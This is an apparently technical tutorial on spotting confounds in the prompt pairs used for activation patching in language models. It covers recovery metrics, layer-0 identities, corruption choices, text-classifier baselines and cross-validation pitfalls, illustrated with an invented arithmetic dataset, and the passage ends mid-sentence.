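# Detecting Confounds in Activation Patching Datasets

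## Activation patching, paired prompts and confounds

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, stores some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt), and copies them into the model's run on a second prompt. If the output changes, the copied activations are related to whatever differs between the two prompts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, still count it among the field's primary tools.

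The meaning of a changed output depends heavily on the two prompts. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents the truth of a statement, and pairs true statements with false ones. If the true statements are also shorter, length is a confound, because the copied activations carry information about both length and truth, and either could have changed the output. Text-only classifiers, probes on the model's layers, and control interventions can expose confounds. These checks come from several lines of research, and no protocol for combining them appears to have become standard.

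### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them at numbered positions from left to right. At each position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. At layer 0 this vector is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token (some designs add a second embedding for the position). Every later layer adds the output of an attention block and then that of a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this additive picture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the step from one layer to the next reads, in slightly shortened notation:

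h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention block has added its output but before the MLP has added its own. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the next-token probabilities.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at a given position can read from that position and all earlier ones, while the MLP works only on its own position. Two prompts that share their first ten tokens therefore have identical activations at those ten positions in every layer. After the first differing token, positions that hold the same token in both prompts still have identical activations at layer 0, but their activations can differ in later layers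 because attention carries the difference forward.

### The three runs

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The model should complete the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
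2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored clean one. Everything downstream of that place then computes with the new value.

If the patched run's output moves towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower prompt from the Colosseum prompt. "Corrupted" here means that the Colosseum prompt lacks the behaviour under study, not that the sentence contains an error.

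The chosen place can be the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP, or the output of one attention head (an attention block has several heads working in parallel). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with coarse patches of the residual stream and then moving to finer components. Researchers normally repeat the third run across layers and positions, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

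### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour. This tests whether the activations they replaced were necessary.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect because B is sufficient. This makes null results hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, states that if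 the patched output stays unchanged, the relevant information lay elsewhere in the model. In the AND case that conclusion would be false, because the circuit needs the information in A.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the disagreement as an interaction term. In their analysis, the effect of noising a component equals the effect of denoising it plus this term, which measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. If we score the toy circuit's output as 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, then in the AND case denoising A has an effect of 0, noising A has an effect of 1, and the interaction is +1. In the OR case, denoising A has an effect of 1, noising A has an effect of 0, and the interaction is −1.

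They also measured how much the patching direction matters in real models by ranking all attention heads under each direction and correlating the two rankings. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On a task about comparing years, where the prompts differ more, it fell as low as 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model. The interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer, so tightly matched pairs have a benefit besides reducing confounds. With loosely matched pairs, a patching score is hard to interpret without knowing which direction produced it.

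### Recovery

Comparing patches requires a measure of how far each one moved the output. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer ("Paris" minus "Rome" in the landmark example). Zhang and Nanda prefer it to the probability of the right answer, partly because a component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change the difference. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because when the corrupted run has already pushed that answer's probability close to zero, it can't fall much further.

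Recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that a patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The gap is 3 − (−2) = 5, the patch closed 1 − (−2) = 3 of it, and the recovery is 3/5 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it reproduced the clean result. A value above 1 means the patch overshot the clean result, and a negative value means it pushed the output further from the clean answer than the corrupted prompt had. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) copied activations at three positions at once in five small models and obtained average recoveries between 0.92 and 1.06. In a noising experiment, the same formula gives 1 if the patch has no effect and 0 if it lowers the output all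 the way to the corrupted level.

Other papers use this ratio under different names and with different metrics. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, computes it with the logit of the clean answer alone and calls it faithfulness. With any metric, if the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the gap in the denominator is close to zero and a trivial change in the output yields an enormous recovery. For this reason, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, keeps only pairs with a gap above 0.5 and a positive clean score.

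A patch can also produce a moderate recovery just by damaging the model's processing. With the same numbers as before, if the damage leaves the model with no preference between the two answers, the logit difference becomes 0 and the recovery is (0 + 2)/5 = 0.4, although the patch conveyed nothing about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and recommend checking the two logits separately, to see whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's logit merely fell.

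### What a pair has to change, and what it should not

Copying an activation from one position to the same position in another run assumes that the two prompts' tokens line up. Zhang and Nanda swap the key tokens for related ones and keep the number of tokens equal. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares the prompts in each pair token by token, marks the positions where they differ, and excludes pairs of unequal length.

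The clean and corrupted prompts have to differ in at least one position, so a difference in text is not in itself a confound. If the prompts were identical, there would be no gap to recover, and if they differed only in ways that preserve the answer, there might be hardly any. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of research, distinguishes answer-changing from answer-preserving corruptions. Answer-changing corruptions replace the part of the prompt that determines the answer, and help find the components involved. Answer-preserving corruptions, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant added sentence, test whether a finding survives a superficial change.

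The target variable is the property the researcher wants to study, such as whether a statement is true. A nuisance variable is any other property of the prompts, such as their length, the presence of a particular word, or whether a number is odd or even. A confound is a nuisance variable that differs systematically between the clean and corrupted prompts and could account for the result. If the clean prompt is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, length does not differ systematically, so it cannot by itself explain an effect that has the same direction in every pair.

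The research question determines which properties are targets and which are nuisances, so the prompt pair has to fit the question. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" brings out the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian translation brings out the parts that track the language of the text, and may not affect how the model recalls the fact. A positive result is about whatever differed between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corruption can change which components a study identifies.

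Sometimes the target variable cannot change without a nuisance variable changing too. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how models pick the larger of two numbers. For example, if the clean prompt contains 80 and 50, the corrupted prompt might replace 80 with 20, so that the answer becomes 50. This changes which position holds the larger number, which is the target, but it also changes the number at that position. The right metric can separate the two. If a patch from the clean run into the corrupted run carried the number itself, the patched model would answer 80. If it carried the information that this position holds the larger number, the model would answer 20, even though 20 is the smaller number in its prompt. The study therefore compared the logit of 20 with that of 50, and the patched models did answer with the smaller number.

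### Linear probes

Patching changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a concept from another model's hidden representations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of an activation vector h by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It assigns one label if this score, w·h + b, is positive and the other if it is negative. With paired prompts the label is usually clean or corrupted, and training a separate probe at each layer shows at which layers the two classes can be told apart. Because a probe learns correlations, it can use any property that separates the classes, including one that the researcher never meant to vary. This makes probes useful for finding confounds.

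### An arithmetic example

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models detect errors in worked arithmetic problems in *The Validation Gap*. They generated 6,000 pairs of prompts for each combination of eight templates and two error types. In each pair, one prompt contained a correct solution and the other a solution with one wrong number, and the model had to judge the solution valid or invalid. They used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the components involved. Their clean prompts were the ones with the error, because error detection was the behaviour under study.

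Each solution states its result twice, once in the calculation and once in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The two numbers match in the correct solutions and differ in those with a single error, so whether they match perfectly predicts whether the solution is valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the attention heads they identified check only whether the numbers match, and named them consistency heads. They also examined the heads' attention on prompts with the same wrong number in both places. Without that follow-up, readers could easily have mistaken the heads for a mechanism that checks sums.

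These problems are easier to follow in a smaller dataset, invented here for illustration. Each prompt is a true statement, such as "36 + 48 = 84", or a false one, such as "36 + 48 = 85", followed by "True or false?". True statements are the clean prompts and false ones the corrupted prompts. The target variable is the truth of the statement, and the metric is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". We assume that the model's tokenizer encodes every number as one token, so the two prompts in a pair differ only at the number after the equals sign.

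Some patching results on such a pair are known in advance. Everything before the printed answer is the same in both runs, so patching there gives a recovery of 0. Patching the printed answer at layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it gives a recovery of 1 however the model handles numbers. Wang makes a similar point about early layers in general, where patching the differing positions can come close to replacing the input tokens. At the final position of the prompt, recovery instead starts at 0 at layer 0, where both prompts have the same token, and reaches 1 after the last layer, where the activation determines the model's answer. Only the recovery at the layers in between depends on the model.

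The dataset comes in two versions.

| Version | Sum | Clean (true) answer | Corrupted (false) answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 36 + 48 | 84 | 85 |
| Confounded | 27 + 35 | 62 | 63 |
| Confounded | 51 + 19 | 70 | 71 |
| Balanced | 36 + 48 | 84 | 85 |
| Balanced | 37 + 48 | 85 | 84 |
| Balanced | 43 + 48 | 91 | 92 |
| Balanced | 44 + 48 | 92 | 91 |

In the confounded version, every correct sum is even, and every false statement gives the correct sum plus one. True statements therefore end in an even number and false ones in an odd number, so the parity of the printed answer is enough to determine the label, with no need to do the addition. Parity is a nuisance variable here, and it is a confound because it varies with the label across the whole dataset.

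The balanced version uses the sums 84, 85, 91 and 92, and gives them the false answers 85, 84, 92 and 91. If the four sums come up equally often, each printed number appears equally often in true and false statements, so nothing about the number alone, including its parity, predicts the label. The pair built on 36 + 48 is the same in both versions, so finding out whether parity is a confound requires looking at the other pairs in the dataset.

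Balancing the printed numbers leaves one shortcut. In both versions, every false answer is off by one, so it always has the wrong parity. For example, two even numbers are given an odd sum. A model could label every balanced statement correctly by checking parity alone, without computing a sum. This may be harmless in a study of whether the model relates the answer to the operands, but it confounds a claim that the model adds the numbers. Removing this confound would require some errors of two.

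## How a confound changes what a patching result means

Suppose a researcher runs activation patching on the confounded arithmetic dataset, where every true statement ends in an even number and every false one in an odd number. The researcher copies an activation from a true statement into the run on a false one, at the final position in a middle layer, and finds a recovery of 0.6. The patch changed the activation's source from false to true and also from odd to even. Either change could have moved the output, so the researcher can't tell from the recovery which one did.

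Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it misses any component that represents the fact that the answer is a country. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes the aim as a pair that differs in one key detail, but the arithmetic pairs differ in two.

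### Target part, nuisance part and interaction

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let Y(t, n) be the output metric of the corrupted run after the researcher copies in, at one chosen place, the activation from a prompt with truth value t and parity n. Here t is 1 for true and 0 for false, and n is 1 for even and 0 for odd. The corrupted prompt is false and odd, so Y(0, 0) is its unpatched result, and Y(1, 1) is the result after the usual patch from the clean prompt. If truth and parity are the only properties that matter, the effect of the patch splits into three parts:

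Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = T + N + I

- The target part, T = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), is the effect of changing truth alone. The activation would come from a true statement with an odd answer, such as "37 + 48 = 85".
- The nuisance part, N = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), is the effect of changing parity alone, with an activation from "36 + 48 = 86".
- The interaction, I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0), is whatever the joint change adds beyond the two separate ones.

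The split follows from algebra, so it holds for any model. Its interaction is between two properties of the prompt, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an interaction between a component and the rest of the model.

In the earlier example, a patch moved the metric from −2 to 1, an effect of 3 and a recovery of 0.6. Very different activations could produce the same result.

| What the copied activation carries | T | N | I | Total effect | Recovery |
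|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Parity only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Both, with separate effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| A signal that works only if the statement is true and even | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

The clean and corrupted prompts give only the total effect, so they cannot distinguish these rows. Distinguishing them requires control patches that change one property at a time, but the results of those patches can also be misread. In the last row, changing parity alone has no effect, yet the patch would fail if the answer were odd. Truth also has no fixed share of the total, because changing it has an effect of 0 when the answer is odd and 3 when it is even.

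A nuisance variable distorts a dataset's average result only if it varies with the label and affects the output metric. Balancing the dataset stops it from varying with the label. Suppose true statements are even in half of the pairs and odd in the other half. The patch then has an effect of T + N + I in the first half and T − N in the second, assuming that the truth effect T, the parity effect N and their interaction I are the same size in both. The average is T + I/2, which is the effect of truth averaged over odd and even answers. N cancels only in a signed average, so it remains in the result for any single pair and in any ranking that sums absolute effects.

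In an experiment from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the wording of an example sentence fails the second condition. Gao and Gao gave language models a list of sentences, each followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar" that stood for a class (complaints and compliments, for instance), and asked for the label of a new sentence. Their metric was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one, in nats. A difference of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely. In Qwen3-4B, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the metric by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the metric by only 0.08 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. The wording changed in both comparisons, but it had little or no effect of its own on these prompts.

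### Why layer 0 always gives a recovery of 1

In the arithmetic example, patching the printed answer at layer 0 gave a recovery of 1. The same holds for any two prompts of equal length if the researcher overwrites the corrupted run's layer 0 vectors at every position where the tokens differ. Those positions then hold the clean vectors, and all the others held them already. The later layers therefore start from exactly the same state as in the clean run and produce the same logits:

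recovery = (clean − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 1

In effect, the researcher has swapped the input tokens. The score doesn't depend on what the model has learned or how the prompts differ, so it is 1 for a confounded dataset, a balanced dataset or a model with random weights, as long as the two runs differ on the metric.

This is why a large effect at the changed tokens in early layers is not evidence of where the model computes a concept. At layer 0, the vector for "84" encodes the number 84. It can't encode whether 84 is the correct sum, because that depends on the operands, and the vector doesn't yet contain any information about them.

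Gao and Gao prove a less obvious version of the identity. In an attention head, each position has a key, which determines how much attention it receives from other positions, and a value, which is the content they read from it. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then copied the keys and values at the label positions, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original run. In Qwen3-4B this changed the metric by −7.18 nats, exactly as much as swapping the labels in the text. They prove the result layer by layer. If all positions other than the labels match the swapped prompt at a layer's input, attention in that layer uses only keys and values that already match or that the patch has replaced, so those positions also match at the layer's output. The result holds for a randomly initialised transformer, and Gao and Gao conclude that it only tests whether their patching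 code is correct. Patching a narrower range of layers is informative because the proof doesn't cover that case. In SmolLM3-3B, the keys and values in the 22nd to the 30th of its 36 layers accounted for 2.94 of the 5.55 nats.

The identity is exact only at layer 0, but effects slightly above it need similar caution. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patches the first layer's components in Qwen at the differing tokens and treats the recoveries as upper bounds, because such a patch nearly replaces the user's request. Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 because its first MLP strongly influences the output on any task.

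At the other end of the model, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a recovery of exactly 1.000 from patching the last layer's output at the position where the model gives its answer. It uses this result only to check the procedure, because this patch guarantees full recovery. Recovery was not guaranteed one layer earlier, where a block of computation still follows, and it was 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another.

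The informative results therefore lie between these extremes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2026) patched four models that had to predict the output of short Python programs. In some pairs, one prompt had a misleading comment or name, such as "odd" in place of "even". At the changed tokens, the median of the best recovery over all layers was 1.01, typically reached around layer 2. For pairs with a single changed region, we would expect a value near 1 there from the layer 0 identity, whatever the model did with the comment. A few tokens that were identical in both prompts also had a median best recovery of 0.52, around layers 10 and 11. The identity can't explain those, because identical tokens give a recovery of 0 at layer 0. However, the 0.52 median includes only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3.

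The layers at which recovery falls also show where information leaves the changed tokens. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), the corrupted prompts had swapped names, and the metric was the model's preference for the correct description. Restoring the clean activations at the name tokens gave a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and about 0 at layer 24. Certain marker tokens read the names in layers 13 to 16, so restoring the names after that came too late. The fall in recovery doesn't show what the information is, and in the arithmetic dataset it could just as well be parity.

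### What different corruptions trace

Heimersheim and Nanda compare several corruptions of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The table adapts their list of corruptions, showing only the names and adding a column for the answer that should complete each corrupted sentence.

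| Change | Names in the corrupted sentence | Answer | Property traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one or both names, keeping the structure | John and Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| | Alice and Mary … Alice | Mary | |
| | Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | |
| Change who gives the milk | John and Mary … Mary | John | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Swap the two names throughout | Mary and John … Mary | John | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
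| Break the repetition | John and Mary … Alice | None | What is specific to the task, such as the fact that a name occurs twice |
| | Alice and Mary … John | None | |
| Replace all the names with different ones | Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the relevant components |

Changing the clean sentence "John and Mary … John" to either "John and Mary … Mary" or "Mary and John … Mary" changes the answer from Mary to John, but the two changes distinguish between different hypotheses. Suppose an attention head's output means "the answer is the second name", which is Mary in the clean sentence. Copying this output into "John and Mary … Mary" makes the model answer "Mary", which counts as full recovery. Copying it into "Mary and John … Mary" changes nothing, because the second name there is John, which is already the answer. If a researcher wants to know where the model represents the name of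 the indirect object, position is a confound when the clean sentence is paired with "John and Mary … Mary", and using "Mary and John … Mary" instead removes it.

The replacement "Alice and Mary … Alice" preserves the answer, so a metric based on Mary's logit alone may show hardly any gap.

Zhang and Nanda saw the effect of such choices in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified the heads involved in this task. Three of these heads, the name movers, copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they found at most one of the three by patching. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

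More complex tasks offer more ways to build the corrupted prompt. To study multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses one set of corrupted prompts that swaps the letter of the correct option and another that swaps its content. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice with sentences that test for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. They point out that each kind of corrupted prompt would reveal only part of the mechanism that links a pronoun to a person, so they instead replaced activations with an average over 16 examples covering every combination of gender and stereotype.

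*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark competition in which every prompt came with a fixed counterpart for patching. Using the same pairs makes the entries comparable, but any confound in the pairs affects every entry, so agreement between entries is not evidence that the pairs are free of confounds.

### Gaussian noise and token replacement

Some early studies added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the clean prompt's key tokens, such as the name of a landmark, instead of using a second prompt. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with symmetric token replacement, the kind of swap that turns the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt.

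The main test used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. It restored the clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign that the model recalls facts in its early and middle MLPs. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement, depending on how many layers were patched together.

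They also tested the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and found that token replacement and noise identified different sets of heads. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement produced the same pattern with the names reversed, while noise left attention split between the names, with 0.26 on the correct one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of heads that normally steer the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 times its clean value after token replacement, but only 0.49 times after noise.

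Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model by producing inputs unlike any seen in training, though they call their evidence tentative. Noise adds a nuisance variable because the clean prompts contain only real tokens, while the corrupted ones contain vectors that match no token. A patch's measured effect may then include repairing this disruption as well as supplying the fact. Noise did not always give higher peaks, however, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a larger model, token replacement gave more concentrated effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist, and Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise was no longer used often.

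*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the choice of ordinary tokens matters too. The study had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. It used automated patching to extract circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce the behaviour. The circuits differed with token frequency and were larger for rarer tokens. Yet in every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Finding different components on two datasets therefore does not establish that a nuisance variable has changed the mechanism, because the model may be computing the same thing on both.

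### Prompts of different lengths

When two prompts differ in length, their tokens don't line up, so a patch moves activations between positions that don't correspond. The landmark prompts are an example, if we count each word as one token.

| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | Eiffel | Colosseum |
| 3 | Tower | is |
| 4 | is | in |
| 5 | in | |

Patching position 3 puts an activation for "Tower" where the model was processing "is". At position 4, the model is about to predict the city in the corrupted run, but the activation from the clean run is for "is", the word before "in". Any effect therefore combines the change of landmark with a change of grammatical role. Even the layer 0 identity fails, because overwriting all four positions produces "The Eiffel Tower is", which is not the clean prompt. If clean prompts are longer throughout a dataset,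 this mismatch occurs in every pair, and averaging won't remove it.

The simplest remedy, keeping the lengths equal, limits what a study can cover. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* examines how models recover from four kinds of damaged input, but applies patching only to replaced and misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting distracting ones changes the number of tokens. Abdelsalam and colleagues had to find edits that all four models' tokenizers split into equal numbers of tokens.

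Another option is to align the prompts at a shared reference point. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares prompts of different lengths that share a fixed response, and counts positions from the start of the response. The patched tokens then correspond, although they still follow prompts of different lengths.

Haklay and colleagues deal with varying lengths across a whole dataset by labelling spans of tokens. In sentences such as "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", they label "war" as the subject. "Black Plague" in another sentence gets the same label, although it is longer. Their method estimates the importance of each connection between components, using a fast approximation of patching, and proceeds in three steps:

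1. It scores the connections between individual token positions in each example.
2. It adds up the scores of all connections that run between the same two spans, then averages the sums over the dataset.
3. It builds a circuit from the highest-scoring connections between spans, and translates this circuit back into token positions to test it on each example.

If positions are not scored separately, a connection with a positive effect at one position and a negative effect at another can seem unimportant because the scores cancel, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched the full model's behaviour with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. Spans defined by a language model worked about as well as those defined by people, as long as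 the language model was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study.

The spans must occur in the same order in every example, so Haklay and colleagues split the indirect object sentences into two datasets by which name came first. The labels align examples with each other, but they don't align a clean prompt with its corrupted version. For the indirect object task, Haklay and colleagues still used corrupted prompts with the same structure as the clean ones. A dataset whose clean prompts are systematically longer than its corrupted ones would therefore need new pairs, even if every span were labelled.

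## Checking the prompt pairs from the text alone

The prompts alone determine whether a nuisance variable varies with the label, so a researcher can check this without running the model.

### Comparing the two classes

The simplest check is to list the tokens that differ in each pair and read down the list. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, the clean answers are even (84, 62, 70) and the corrupted ones are odd (85, 63, 71), which is visible within a few rows.

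Counts can expose differences between the two classes that are harder to see in a list of prompts. The obvious features to compare are length, punctuation, the final token and the frequency of each token. Even a one-token difference in length matters if the clean prompt is always longer. The final token matters because researchers often patch or probe at the last position. If only the clean prompts end in a full stop, the activations at that position differ from layer 0 onwards for a reason unrelated to the target.

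These comparisons should use the tokens that the model receives. Chat software often adds a token marking the beginning of the text, and the tokenizer may then add a second one. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that this duplicate left a probe on a Mistral model at chance, and that removing the extra token changed both the selected layer and the score. Reading the prompts would not have revealed this problem, although it was not a confound.

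### Training a text classifier

A classifier can search many features at once. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and ignores word order. An n-gram classifier counts sequences of n adjacent words or characters. Many studies then apply TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of words found in most prompts. Logistic regression learns one weight per feature and predicts "clean" or "corrupted" from the weighted sum, much as a linear probe does with activations. Its accuracy on prompts it was not trained on is the text baseline, or floor.

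The floor depends on the choice of features, so it makes sense to try several and keep the best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts and compared them with classifiers that used single words, words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or prompt length alone. The character classifier did best and became the baseline. All the classifiers used the same train-test split as the probes.

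Suppose the confounded arithmetic dataset has several hundred pairs. A classifier given only the last digit of the printed answer scores 100%, but one that treats each number as a separate word can miss the pattern. For example, if 62 and 63 occur in only one pair and that pair is in the test data, the classifier has learned no weights for them, so its prediction is a guess.

In the balanced version, neither the last digit nor a weighted sum of single words predicts the label, so the expected score is 50%. A decision tree given the last digits of both the operands and the answer could still reach 100%, because every false answer still has the wrong parity. The 50% floor therefore holds only for the features and type of classifier used.

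A high floor does not always reveal a confound either. If every clean prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and every corrupted one mentions the Colosseum, a text classifier will score 100% using only the words the researcher meant to change. The classifier's largest weights show which words it uses. Masking the intended words and retraining shows whether anything else in the prompts predicts the label. The masking test would miss parity in the arithmetic dataset, because parity changes in the same token as the target.

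### Keeping both members of a pair together

Researchers usually estimate held-out accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into several parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set.

Both members of a pair should be in the same fold. Suppose "36 + 48 = 84" is in the training data and "36 + 48 = 85" is in the test data. The prompts are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a classifier that associates these operands with "true" will get the test prompt wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports such a case with paired questions. A probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.244, well below chance, when individual prompts were split at random, and 0.56 when pairs were kept together.

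Leakage between folds raises the score instead if the related items tend to share a label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces inflated results in earlier work to random splits that put items built from the same question on both sides. Sometimes grouping changes very little, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of errors in reasoning, where AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between grouped and ungrouped folds. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Grouping takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to skip it.

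### Why balanced data can score below chance

Balancing a dataset can produce below-chance scores even when the pairs are grouped, as the four balanced arithmetic pairs show. The true answer is even in two of them (36 + 48 and 44 + 48) and odd in the other two (37 + 48 and 43 + 48).

Suppose a classifier's only feature is parity, and we hold out the pair built on 36 + 48. The true answer is odd in two of the remaining three pairs and even in one, so the classifier learns that odd answers are true and wrongly labels 84 false and 85 true. The same happens whichever pair we hold out, because the true answers in most of the remaining pairs have the opposite parity to the one we removed. The cross-validated accuracy is therefore 0%, although parity and truth are unrelated in the full dataset.

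*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in brain imaging. In its example, four scanning runs each present conditions A and B once, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. The measurement is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for whichever comes second, so it contains no information about the condition itself. Both conditions have a mean of 15, so a t-test, which compares means, finds no difference, but a classifier tested on one run at a time scores 0%.

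To diagnose such errors, Görgen and colleagues recommend applying the same analysis to the variables of the experimental design, to control measurements and to simulated data with no effect. In their example, accuracy is 100% when the classifier's input is the condition itself, as it should be, 50% when it is the run number, and about 50% on average when it is random data. Accuracy is 0% when the input is the position within the run, which identifies the problem. An ordinary t-test on that variable would have missed it. For a patching dataset, the equivalent is to give the classifier parity, length and other nuisance variables one at a time, with the same folds as the main analysis. If accuracy is well above or below 50% for a variable, that variable could also affect a probe's score.

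The remedy is to balance each fold as well as the whole dataset. Görgen and colleagues hold out two runs with opposite orders, which brings the score to exactly 50%. In the arithmetic example, we could hold out 36 + 48 and 37 + 48 together. Parity then has no net relation to truth in the two remaining pairs, so the classifier can't learn to use it. Randomizing the order in each run is a weaker remedy. It gives 50% on average, but with four runs a single experiment scores 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 and 100% with probability 1/8. The bias is often less extreme in larger datasets, but Görgen and colleagues warn that it can still hide real effects.

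### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Once a researcher has a floor, a probe's score can be judged against it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

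normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1, a probe accuracy of 0.9 recovers 80% of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling when the floor is 0.5, but only 50% when the floor is 0.8. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, the floor and the ceiling are both 1, which leaves no headroom, so even perfect probe accuracy is not evidence that the model computes sums.

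For numerical targets, Garg uses R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. If T is the target and O is the restricted information, the exact floor is

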